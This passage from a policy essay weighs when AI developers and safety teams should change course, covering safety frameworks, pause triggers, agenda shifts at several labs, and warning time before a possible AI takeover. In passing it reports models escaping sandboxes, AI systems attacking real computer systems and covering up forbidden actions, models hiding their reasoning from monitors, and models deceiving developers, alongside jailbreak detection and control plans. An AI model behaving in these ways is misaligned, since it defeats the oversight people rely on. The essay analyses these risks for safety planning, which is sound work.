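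The frameworks concern what models can do, while the two OpenAI pauses came after failures to contain them. An escape from a sandbox is a much clearer sign than a benchmark score, because it needs no baseline and a company can define it in a sentence. Frameworks could require an automatic halt after incidents of this kind, such as any unauthorised connection to the internet. But an incident with a more capable model might leave no time to respond.

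### How precise and checkable the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed outside assessment, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

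Most companies also kept discretion over decisions that a trigger is supposed to settle in advance. They wrote that they "may consider" pausing or will act "as appropriate", and often left unclear who makes the final decision. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification, and argue that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is making a sensible correction or backing away from a commitment.

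Low scores when measured against nuclear power are unsurprising in a field this young. The scores also depend on the graders' judgement and measure what companies wrote down, which can differ from what they do. The more useful figure is probably 54%, the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers. Each of those practices is already in use at one or more companies, so the industry cannot easily call them impractical.

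Regulators have begun to give the frameworks legal weight. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. What counts as a violation is still unclear. These laws may also encourage companies to make vaguer promises, since they can be fined for breaking them. The fine is tiny for a company like Anthropic, so embarrassment is probably the larger risk, and vague wording protects against that too.

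Outside reviewers are better placed than before, but Anthropic still sets the terms of their work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the report itself, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. For the November reports, METR had far more data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important, which is how the public knows that most of the best evidence is missing. Anthropic explained that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but the same reason will apply to almost any good evidence about how AI speeds up research.

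### RAND's review triggers

In their 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues say planners should reassess longer timelines once AI completes multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a strategic response, partly because past milestones led to little policy change and partly because the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They would instead use indicators to organise regular assessment and give people a shared vocabulary.

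The two positions are consistent because one is about when to reconsider and the other is about what to do. They also conflict less with companies' frameworks than they first appear to, because Sarma and colleagues want security measures to follow demonstrated capabilities and to be planned around the shorter of the plausible timelines.

**Multiweek software projects.** As of December 2026, the evidence does not clearly show that AI has met this condition, but it may be close. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. IFP reports that on an open-ended AI safety research project with a time budget of five to seven days, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%. But that was about a week of research, not a multiweek software project. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also reported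 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure. Sarma and colleagues do not say how often a model must succeed, so a single impressive project might be enough, or the condition might require a success rate that a manager could rely on.

**More than half of AI research.** Anthropic has probably met this trigger, depending on what "substantially automated" means. In August it reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), but code is only part of research. Cotra's estimate that AI now multiplies the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten is stronger evidence, and it is close to the twelve that staff reported informally. If that is right, AI supplies roughly nine-tenths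 of the effective research labour, although people still choose most of the directions. Google appears not to have met the condition, since people steer or contribute to most of its code changes. No company directly publishes the share of its research that AI does.

Planners who still rely on long timelines should review their assumptions without waiting for these points to be settled. A review takes little effort, and there is already enough reason for one because one trigger has probably been met at a leading company and another may be close.

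Later events also support the report's warning about milestones. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that models were still well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By September models had reached 94%, as Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). This did not settle any policy question, but an indicator that goes from far off to no longer useful in under a year needs checking about once a month. Sarma and colleagues themselves expect yearly assessments to be too slow if transformative AI arrives this decade.

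### The case for binding triggers

The same history can support the opposite conclusion. Past milestones may have changed little because nobody had promised to do anything when they arrived. When a model passes a professional exam, nothing has to follow unless a law or contract requires it. Several companies did strengthen their safeguards in 2025 in response to the one milestone with a demanding promise attached, possible help with biological weapons.

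A binding rule also limits a company's freedom to reinterpret it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August report, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event. He also expects a developer to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. Even so, he wants companies to honour thresholds when they think the crossing "should not count". A commitment that its author drops whenever they disagree with it provides no more protection than the author's judgement alone. The executives followed stopping rules better when others had set them, which is some evidence that outsiders should write or apply the rule.

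The strongest argument against binding rules is that a badly chosen one can do harm, for example by stopping safety research as well as other work, or by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Anthropic gave the second reason when it dropped its promise to pause even if other companies did not. This is a good argument against unilateral rules, and it supports rules that cover every company at once.

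In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "pace" automated AI development. The letter did not define pacing, and IFP has tried to define it as an if-then rule. The government and industry would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move people and computing power from that research to deploying existing AI more widely, or to work that makes further automation safer.

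IFP accepts that research paced in this sense might still advance much faster than AI does today, as long as sudden jumps in dangerous abilities do not come every week. It also thinks a plan made now would be better than what a frightened government might impose after a disaster, such as a ban on new data centres.

The proposal's main weakness, like that of the companies' frameworks, is in how it sets thresholds. IFP wants "careful analysis" to set them but suggests no figures, and the experience with Anthropic's doubling threshold shows that choosing a number is not enough. IFP's 23 preparatory measures would help with what else is needed. They include a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, legal requirements for companies to disclose how they manage automated research, and technology for verifying what happens inside data centres. Verification matters because a company that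 slows down needs to know that its rivals, including those in China, are doing the same.

A modest binding rule could require any company whose measured progress reached 1.5 times an agreed baseline to give a government evaluator the unredacted evidence within 30 days. The company would also have to delay using its newest model for capabilities research until the evaluator had reported, for at most another 30 days. Setting the threshold this low allows for measurement error, and a false alarm would mean at most two months of doing that research with the previous model. People who had seen the evidence would then decide whether to pause. This answers most of RAND's objection, because the automatic requirements are small enough to be appropriate in nearly any circumstances.

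Companies can agree on such a rule more easily before they know whom it will affect. IFP notes that part of the disagreement over pacing comes from different predictions about how much AI will speed up research. Someone who doesn't expect much acceleration gives up very little by accepting a threshold they think nobody will reach. Anthropic has now declared that it has reached one, and Google may be close to one too, so fewer companies can still accept a threshold without giving anything up.

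## How safety researchers have changed agenda

Frontier safety frameworks cover what a company does with its models, and research teams have to decide for themselves when an agenda has failed. A few have published accounts of how they decided.

### MIRI puts policy ahead of research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has changed course several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, at first to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to its strategy update (MIRI, 2024), they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later concluded that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to aligning such systems. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people concerned about threats to humanity. In 2013 it moved to theoretical research it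 calls Agent Foundations, and in 2017 to a new set of alignment projects that needed much more engineering.

The 2017 agenda is the clearest failure. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They had no replacement ready, and MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for one while supporting its older projects on a smaller scale.

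Two developments in 2023 led MIRI to make policy and communications its top priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some MIRI staff had expected, which made those staff more pessimistic about the time left. The public and politicians also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

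MIRI attributes the change to these events and to its general principle of dropping any belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong. The principle is sensible, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough to justify a change. The change took two to three years from Soares's admission, which is slow for an organisation whose researchers, polled in late 2023, gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI.

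MIRI also needed time to make the shift after deciding on it. In December 2024 a member of its communications team told a forum user called Roko that making the shift was much of the reason 2024 had looked quieter from outside than 2023. MIRI was also doing much less alignment research than before. One staff member had dissented in the strategy update, arguing that MIRI was best at research. This person wanted technical work that would support safety standards, and expected more from persuading decision makers at AI companies than from regulation over the next one to three years.

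The loss of research matters for MIRI's plan because a halt only helps if someone uses the extra time to make AI safe. MIRI answers that alignment research is unlikely to succeed without that time, so getting it comes first. Soares and Yudkowsky also think that people should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Someone who doubts that governments will ever agree to a halt has good reason to side with the dissenter.

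MIRI's fallback is a good example of option value. If governments are unwilling to halt AI development now, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. Its governance team argues that even people sceptical about misalignment should want this, since it would also help against terrorism and instability between states.

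### Google DeepMind tests sparse autoencoders

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, and a single number often has no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses each list as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each feature would match an idea a person could name. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to do more basic science on sparse autoencoders and to scale them to larger models.

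In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team reported a test of whether this work had made anything new possible. They chose a task that people outside interpretability would care about, detecting that a user intends harm. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards. The team trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on about 3,900 others, with kinds of jailbreak absent from the training prompts. They expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

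The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how to weight the model's internal numbers. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set, it ranked the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. A detector that used a single feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it handled familiar prompts well but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

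Sparse autoencoders did help in one way. A feature that responded to question marks led the team to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team corrected this, which probably improved the linear probe as well, since the probe could otherwise have learned to detect question marks.

Smith and colleagues found the results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". They gave sparse autoencoders lower priority because other groups had found similar problems when trying to detect concepts, remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) showed that simpler methods could match the apparent successes of sparse autoencoders. Two of that paper's five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind report, so the two were not fully independent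 evidence.

This case comes closest to having a condition set in advance. The team picked a task and a baseline, and reasoned that a good score would justify more work, but it was less clear about what a bad score would mean. Afterwards, Smith and colleagues became unsure whether even a perfect sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They may be right, but a team that wanted to continue could have used the same argument to dismiss the test. Their conditions for returning to the agenda are also loose. They would need to see either an important and tractable new direction or significant progress on the method's core problems.

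The change soon went beyond one tool. In December 2025 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Smith and other members of the team, described a shift over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems that bear directly on making AGI safe. The team seems to have lost fairly little by this so far. It kept sparse autoencoders for exploring data and puzzling failures, and later evidence supports the decision. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test in which they knew the true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

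### Anthropic's interpretability team shortens its horizon

Anthropic's team had a similar long-term aim of understanding neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

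Researchers changed agenda partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to produce, but Lindsey puts more weight on the urgent demand for ways to inspect models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When developers can learn less from what a model writes, they have more need to inspect its internal activity. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so. Methods that translate a model's internal activity into text work well enough for Anthropic to base monitors on them, but not well enough for those monitors to be its main defence.

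Lindsey dates the shift to the past year, so the December post announced a change that was already well under way. Funders and researchers who plan around another team's published agenda may be about a year behind. None of Lindsey's reasons for the shift is a condition the team had set in advance.

The team's possible loss is harder to see than MIRI's. Work on a full understanding of networks has no deadline, while a security incident needs an explanation this week, so the team can keep postponing the long-term work without anyone deciding to abandon it. The team still plans basic research on how models think and generalise, which limits the loss. A team in this position could protect the long-term work by reserving a fixed share of staff time for it and reviewing that share on a set date.

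### Goodfire keeps the ambitious goal

The company Goodfire has kept the goal that the other two teams moved away from, which is understanding whole networks. Writing for Goodfire, Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this goal is achievable and that the evidence which discouraged researchers was misleading.

That evidence came largely from early image models. Many of their neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts, and they developed sparse autoencoders partly to separate those concepts. Cammarata instead attributes the mixed neurons to flaws in the models' design and weak tools for studying them. Early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the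 last layer of InceptionV1, the model they studied most. Cammarata reports that after ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Goodfire makes the same claim about language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when the company removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The writer thinks some of this work will carry over to the leading companies' models, but notes that outsiders can't check because the designs are secret.

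This is only partly a case of persistence. Cammarata had accepted the discouraging evidence before rejecting it, and Goodfire kept the goal but dropped the usual method, whereas people in the escalation experiments put more money into the same failing plan. Others also considered it reasonable to continue. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of some of the negative results, says that people with a promising direction could reasonably keep working on a more ambitious version of sparse autoencoders.

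Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. If it is right, two leading teams turned away from full understanding shortly before it became practical. If it is wrong, Goodfire will have spent scarce time on a goal that cannot produce useful results soon enough. A team deciding whether to quit should ask whether bad results count against its method or its goal, because the DeepMind test was strong evidence against one method but much weaker evidence about the goal.

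### How much the four accounts can prove

In each of the three changes of agenda, the group made a fresh judgement after several kinds of evidence had built up. Three cases are too few to show that preset conditions play no part in how researchers change course. Even if half of all changes followed a condition written beforehand, three cases chosen at random would include no such change about one time in eight.

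These cases are also a selective sample. Groups write public explanations when they are comfortable with a decision, so the record leaves out teams that drifted, closed quietly, or should have changed and did not. They also write after deciding, when people tend to remember the evidence as clearer than it was. The two laboratory teams also influenced each other, so they are closer to one case than two. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested as one reason for DeepMind's change.

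All three groups also moved towards work that might matter sooner, so they provide no test of Delaney's claim that it is easier to move from short-timeline work to long-timeline work than the reverse. The MIRI case shows only that the reverse move can take years.

Better records would make later cases more useful. Anthropic already archives the original version of each goal in its safety roadmap that it completes or substantially changes. For example, it planned to finish a system that searches for ways past its weapons filters by January 1, 2027, and stated "moderate confidence" in meeting that date. The archive lists the goal as completed on October 6, 2026. A research team could publish the same details for its agenda, along with the result that would lead it to stop.

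### Plans that say when to switch

Four plans do try to name such conditions in advance, though for a company's or a government's whole strategy.

Anthropic published the first in 2023, as part of a general statement of its views on safety. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the company's view that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere "from very easy to impossible". Anthropic therefore planned a portfolio of research for three cases. If alignment was easy, the main dangers would be misuse and social disruption. If it was moderately hard, careful research could determine whether advanced AI was safe. If it was practically impossible, Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and warn the world's institutions, so that they could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

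Anthropic did not specify what evidence would move it from one case to another. Its later capability thresholds did not do so either, because they concern what models can do, not how hard they are to align. Its Bumpers plan came closer, since repeated failures to retrain a model would suggest that alignment is difficult. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the company's approach good if the problems are difficult but its methods can solve them, and thinks things look grim for everyone if they are much harder. On that view, Anthropic has in practice prepared mainly for the middle case. It could reply that its kind of research is useful only in the middle case, but then it matters even more to know when that case is no longer plausible.

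Clymer's 2025 plan is for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma, which is within a few months of the leading AI companies and cares only about preventing takeovers by AI or by people using it. Until AI makes software research more than three times as fast as it was with 2024 systems, Magma should build more capable models about as quickly as it can. It should spend most of its safety budget preparing for later dangers by publicising the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and planning security strong enough to stop a hostile state.

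The reasoning is that early models pose little extreme risk and that slowing down alone would not slow anyone else. Preparation is also very valuable if most safety research will happen late. Eight months of AI making that research ten times faster would give the company the equivalent of more than six years of ordinary work, but only if it knows how to use the help.

Once the speed-up passes three, Magma has three possible courses:

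- If a coordinated pause of several months looks plausible, it should always choose that.
- If no pause is likely and rivals are not about to leave it behind, it should work towards handing AI development to trustworthy AI researchers.
- If rivals are about to leave it behind, it should stop competing, put its resources into safety and use the sacrifice to make its warnings credible.

Clymer chose the threefold figure for concreteness and calls it fairly arbitrary. He guessed that a threefold speed-up in software research might make overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times, and if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The trigger has therefore probably fired at Anthropic, although the baselines differ and METR's figures are uncertain. Google's account implies that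 the trigger has not fired at Google. Clymer's plan is also least definite at the point Anthropic has probably now reached, because he holds his choice between the second and third courses only weakly.

The third plan, an alignment roadmap, supplements the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (2026), in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The roadmap covers a worse world, in which a responsible company leads by only one to 12 months and governments help little. It is a rough draft, and it says that a takeover by misaligned AI may be the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan.

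Like Clymer, they expect the situation to change when AI makes AI research labour about three times as productive. The company then continues until its models are capable enough to take over both AI research and technical safety research. At that point it stops making them more capable and uses most of its lead to find out whether it can trust them with the work. The roadmap's notes on departures from this course include the following:

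- If the company's control methods fail before its models are that capable, it could pause earlier. The roadmap's writers think it should probably accept some risk of losing control, so that it has more time to make the handover safe.
- If it has a large lead, it can afford to pause early and again at the main threshold.
- If its security is poor and rivals advance mostly by stealing its work, slowing down costs little, because the rivals slow down too.
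- If it can still control more capable models, and people can still check their research, it may go past the threshold before handing anything over.
- If alignment looks too hard, it should consider letting itself fall behind, or an enormous effort to copy human minds into computers, which might take three to five years even with powerful AI.

These notes are the most detailed of any plan here, but they are hard to apply. A company would have to judge its rivals' progress, the limits of its own control methods and the quality of research that people find difficult to check. The roadmap expects real companies to increase capabilities too quickly and leave the handover too late, so it does not expect them to apply its conditions well.

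Hastings-Woodhouse pays more attention to who decides. She considers a case in which the US government brings all AGI development into one project, presumably to reach AGI before its adversaries. She wants the leaders to keep the option of abandoning that race if they receive compelling evidence that they cannot win it safely. The project would track how well researchers were dealing with deception, jailbreaks and models that exploit flaws in their rewards. It would assign a separate team to each safety agenda and let teams merge to work on one that looked promising.

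Staff would report on new models at regular intervals such as every quarter, whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. For its own tests at the time, OpenAI used a factor of two, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind six. If effective compute grew 35-fold a year, as Anthropic once estimated, OpenAI would test about five times a year, Anthropic two or three times and Google DeepMind twice. The reporting threshold would be well below the level that required a halt, so leaders would have some warning. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, would have to approve each new training run, and both senior leaders and technical staff could call an emergency pause.

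| Plan | What would change the course | How clear it is | Who could see it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 portfolio | Evidence of how hard alignment is | No measure or threshold | Mainly the company, unless a model hides its aims | The company |
| Clymer's plan | AI speeds up software research more than threefold | A number, but an arbitrary one | The company, with a large margin of error | The company |
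| AI 2040 roadmap | Models can take over AI and safety research | Described in detail, without a number | The company, which can only estimate its rivals' progress | The company |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's project | Dates, compute growth or listed abilities prompt reports, and a risk threshold prompts a halt | Clear for reports, still to be set for a halt | Technical staff, risk monitors and auditors | A board with legal authority |

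Of the conditions in the table, the difficulty of alignment is the most informative about danger, but it is also the hardest to observe, because a model that deceives its developers would make alignment look easy. Dates and compute growth are the clearest conditions but the least informative. A plan could therefore use a preset date to force a review of the evidence on alignment. The project's board could conduct that review, but "compelling evidence" is a high standard to meet when the project it supervises exists to win a race. Putting the burden of proof on the people who want to continue would help, and Hastings-Woodhouse partly does this by requiring a positive safety case at each formal checkpoint. The MIRI governance team's research agenda still lists as an open question how a national project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous.

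## Warning time and lead time in a fast takeover

A project that recognises its strategy has become too dangerous also needs enough time to change it. A trigger can therefore work only if

warning time > time to measure + time to decide + lead time

Dewar and colleagues left out the time it takes to measure and decide, which mattered little for an army planning 30 years ahead. In a fast takeover, people could use up much of the warning time by spending weeks checking a measurement and arguing about it.

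### The same trigger at two speeds

Suppose a company expects 12 months between a sign that AI is speeding up its research and the point at which people could no longer stop a misaligned model. It needs two months to measure the speed-up, two to decide what to do and three to move staff to safety work. These steps take seven months, so the trigger works with five months to spare. If progress is twice as fast as the company assumed, the warning time falls to six months and the staff arrive a month too late.

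Some measures take much longer. Rebuilding the company's security might take 18 months, or 22 with measuring and deciding. Even without measuring or deciding, the company has to begin at least six months before the first sign appears, or a year before if progress is fast, so no trigger based on that sign can start the work in time.

| Response | Months needed | With 12 months' warning | With 6 months' warning |
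|---|---|---|---|
| Measure, decide, move staff | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 5 months to spare | 1 month late |
| The same, but the company has already decided and needs two weeks to confirm | 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5 | 6.5 months to spare | 2 weeks to spare |
| The same, but the staff have also trained for the new work | 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5 | 8.5 months to spare | 2.5 months to spare |
| Measure, decide, rebuild security | 2 + 2 + 18 = 22 | 10 months late | 16 months late |

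The table's numbers are invented, but four months for measuring and deciding is about how long Anthropic took to declare that its threshold for faster AI progress had been met. That count starts from the July models that METR thought might already have passed the early warning level. Deciding in advance is usually a defence against commercial pressure, but the table shows that it also saves time, which matters most when the warning is short.

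A company can work out how much faster than expected progress can be before its plan fails. In the example, the seven-month response fits as long as progress is no more than 12/7, or about 1.7, times as fast as the company assumed. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A company that had based its 12 months on the earlier pace would now have about 6.3 months, with a range of 4.3 to 8 months. Because that range includes seven months, the company could not tell from the best available measurement whether its trigger still works.

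Continuing acceleration makes this worse. If progress is twice as fast when the sign appears and its speed then doubles every six months, the company makes 12 months' worth of progress in about 4.6 months.

An earlier trigger solves the problem only if a sign is visible early enough. As with the Thames defences, the trigger has to come before the danger point by the rate of change multiplied by the response time. Measured in months of progress at the old speed, that gap is seven months, or 14 if progress is twice as fast. If the earliest visible sign comes only 12 such months before the danger, any trigger will be too late at the doubled speed. The company then has to shorten its response, start before there is any sign, or slow its own progress.

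### What forecasters expect

Nobody has observed a fast takeover, so estimates of warning time have to come from models. The AI Futures Project published the latest set on November 10. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) estimates the arrival date of a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as showing that AI by itself now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They combined this with Anthropic's own figures and several ways of extrapolating.

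| Method | Expected date | Months after November 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The project's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 | 3 |
| Trend in the quality of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 | 8 or 10 |
| Trend in how much each gain in general capability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 | 8 or 13 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software progress alone can sustain the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 | 2 to 13 |
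| Trend in how far AI has automated Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 | About 12 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 | About 19 |

This milestone only roughly marks the end of the warning period, since a company with superhuman AI researchers might still have some time to act. If the warning period ends at the milestone, a seven-month response begun on November 10 would finish in June 2027, in time under most of these methods. An 18-month measure would finish in May 2028, in time only under the last one. All the forecasters now expect the milestone to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

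The six methods provide less evidence than their number suggests, because several depend on METR's report or on what Anthropic and its staff have disclosed. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. Their earlier forecasts are another reason for caution. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly and felt somewhat more confident in them. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. They have investigated why the model was wrong but have reached no firm conclusions.

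That surprise is evidence about warning time, because people who follow these indicators for a living had less than three months' notice that the present pace was likely.

Their forecasts have also moved in both directions. Sarma and colleagues record that in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The milestones differ, but a funder that rebuilt its plan around each new estimate would have moved people out of urgent work and then back into it.

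Other experts' estimates vary widely. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. Later in November, Kokotajlo debated the question with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil puts it at around 20% and has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Both thought that their probabilities were not hugely different and that the world needs a workable plan either way.

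### Who underestimated AI progress, and by how much

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. The table gives some of the results. The two forecasts for coding and mathematics benchmarks are Todd's own, and Todd expected faster progress than most.

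| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes tasks that take people three hours, with 80% success | Most forecasters: end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
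| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Some of these errors would have been large enough to make the example trigger fail. A planner who expected three-hour tasks at the end of 2026 would have thought at the start of that year that 12 months remained, when only about four did. A seven-month response begun then would have finished about three months late.

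Todd gives two reasons for the errors, and both affect how planners should read a signpost. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, which did continue. Todd had also misjudged progress on a curve where each step multiplies the score, so that going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A model that scores 20% is only one step from a trigger set at 40%, though it can look far away.

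Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and their errors were small. Todd suggests that advances they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. A planner could use these leaders' public predictions as the early end of a range, though the leaders have commercial reasons to predict fast progress.

The record does not show that the fastest forecast is usually right. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Todd's revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. Forecasters were also broadly right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment. Because capabilities have come sooner than people expected while the economic effects have not, a trigger tied to jobs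 or growth would probably fire too late for a fast takeover.

Short-term forecasts by people who follow AI closely have also done fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. Forecasters predicted 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They predicted 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, and the best model scored 72.6%. Their only large miss was a hacking benchmark, where they were 20 points too low. One year is longer than the response takes in the example, so forecasts like these could help to set a trigger.

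Forecasts are a weak guide to when a takeover might become possible. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters can be accurate on short, well-defined questions and poor on long, vague ones. They cite a review of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Optimistic forecasts can also attract money and talent, which may speed up development and shorten the warning time.

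### How long preparations take

Sarma and colleagues, like *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, mostly give lead times as "years" without a figure. Individual cases help supply the missing numbers.

**Security against theft.** Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model's weights. Anthropic took 20 months to put its third level of safeguards in place, and those safeguards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. A foreign intelligence service is much harder to stop, so at the same rate of work, defending against one would probably take longer. Even 20 months is more than any of the dates in the first forecast table would allow.

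**International agreements.** *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments at a UN conference agreed that month to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two more years to draft the text, and nobody has decided whether it will be binding. Governments might move faster on a danger that frightened them more. An agreement to pause AI development would also need a technical way to verify what happens inside data centres, and developing one has its own lead time.

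Even the fast routes for government hiring in the United States usually take three to six months, so a government that began hiring only after a warning sign appeared could use up a six-month warning before anyone started work.

Governments act faster in emergencies, but only to a point. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator's advisers did not meet to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine until almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

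**Changing who is in charge.** Political terms last years and so do most chief executives' tenures. Finding a replacement can take months or longer.

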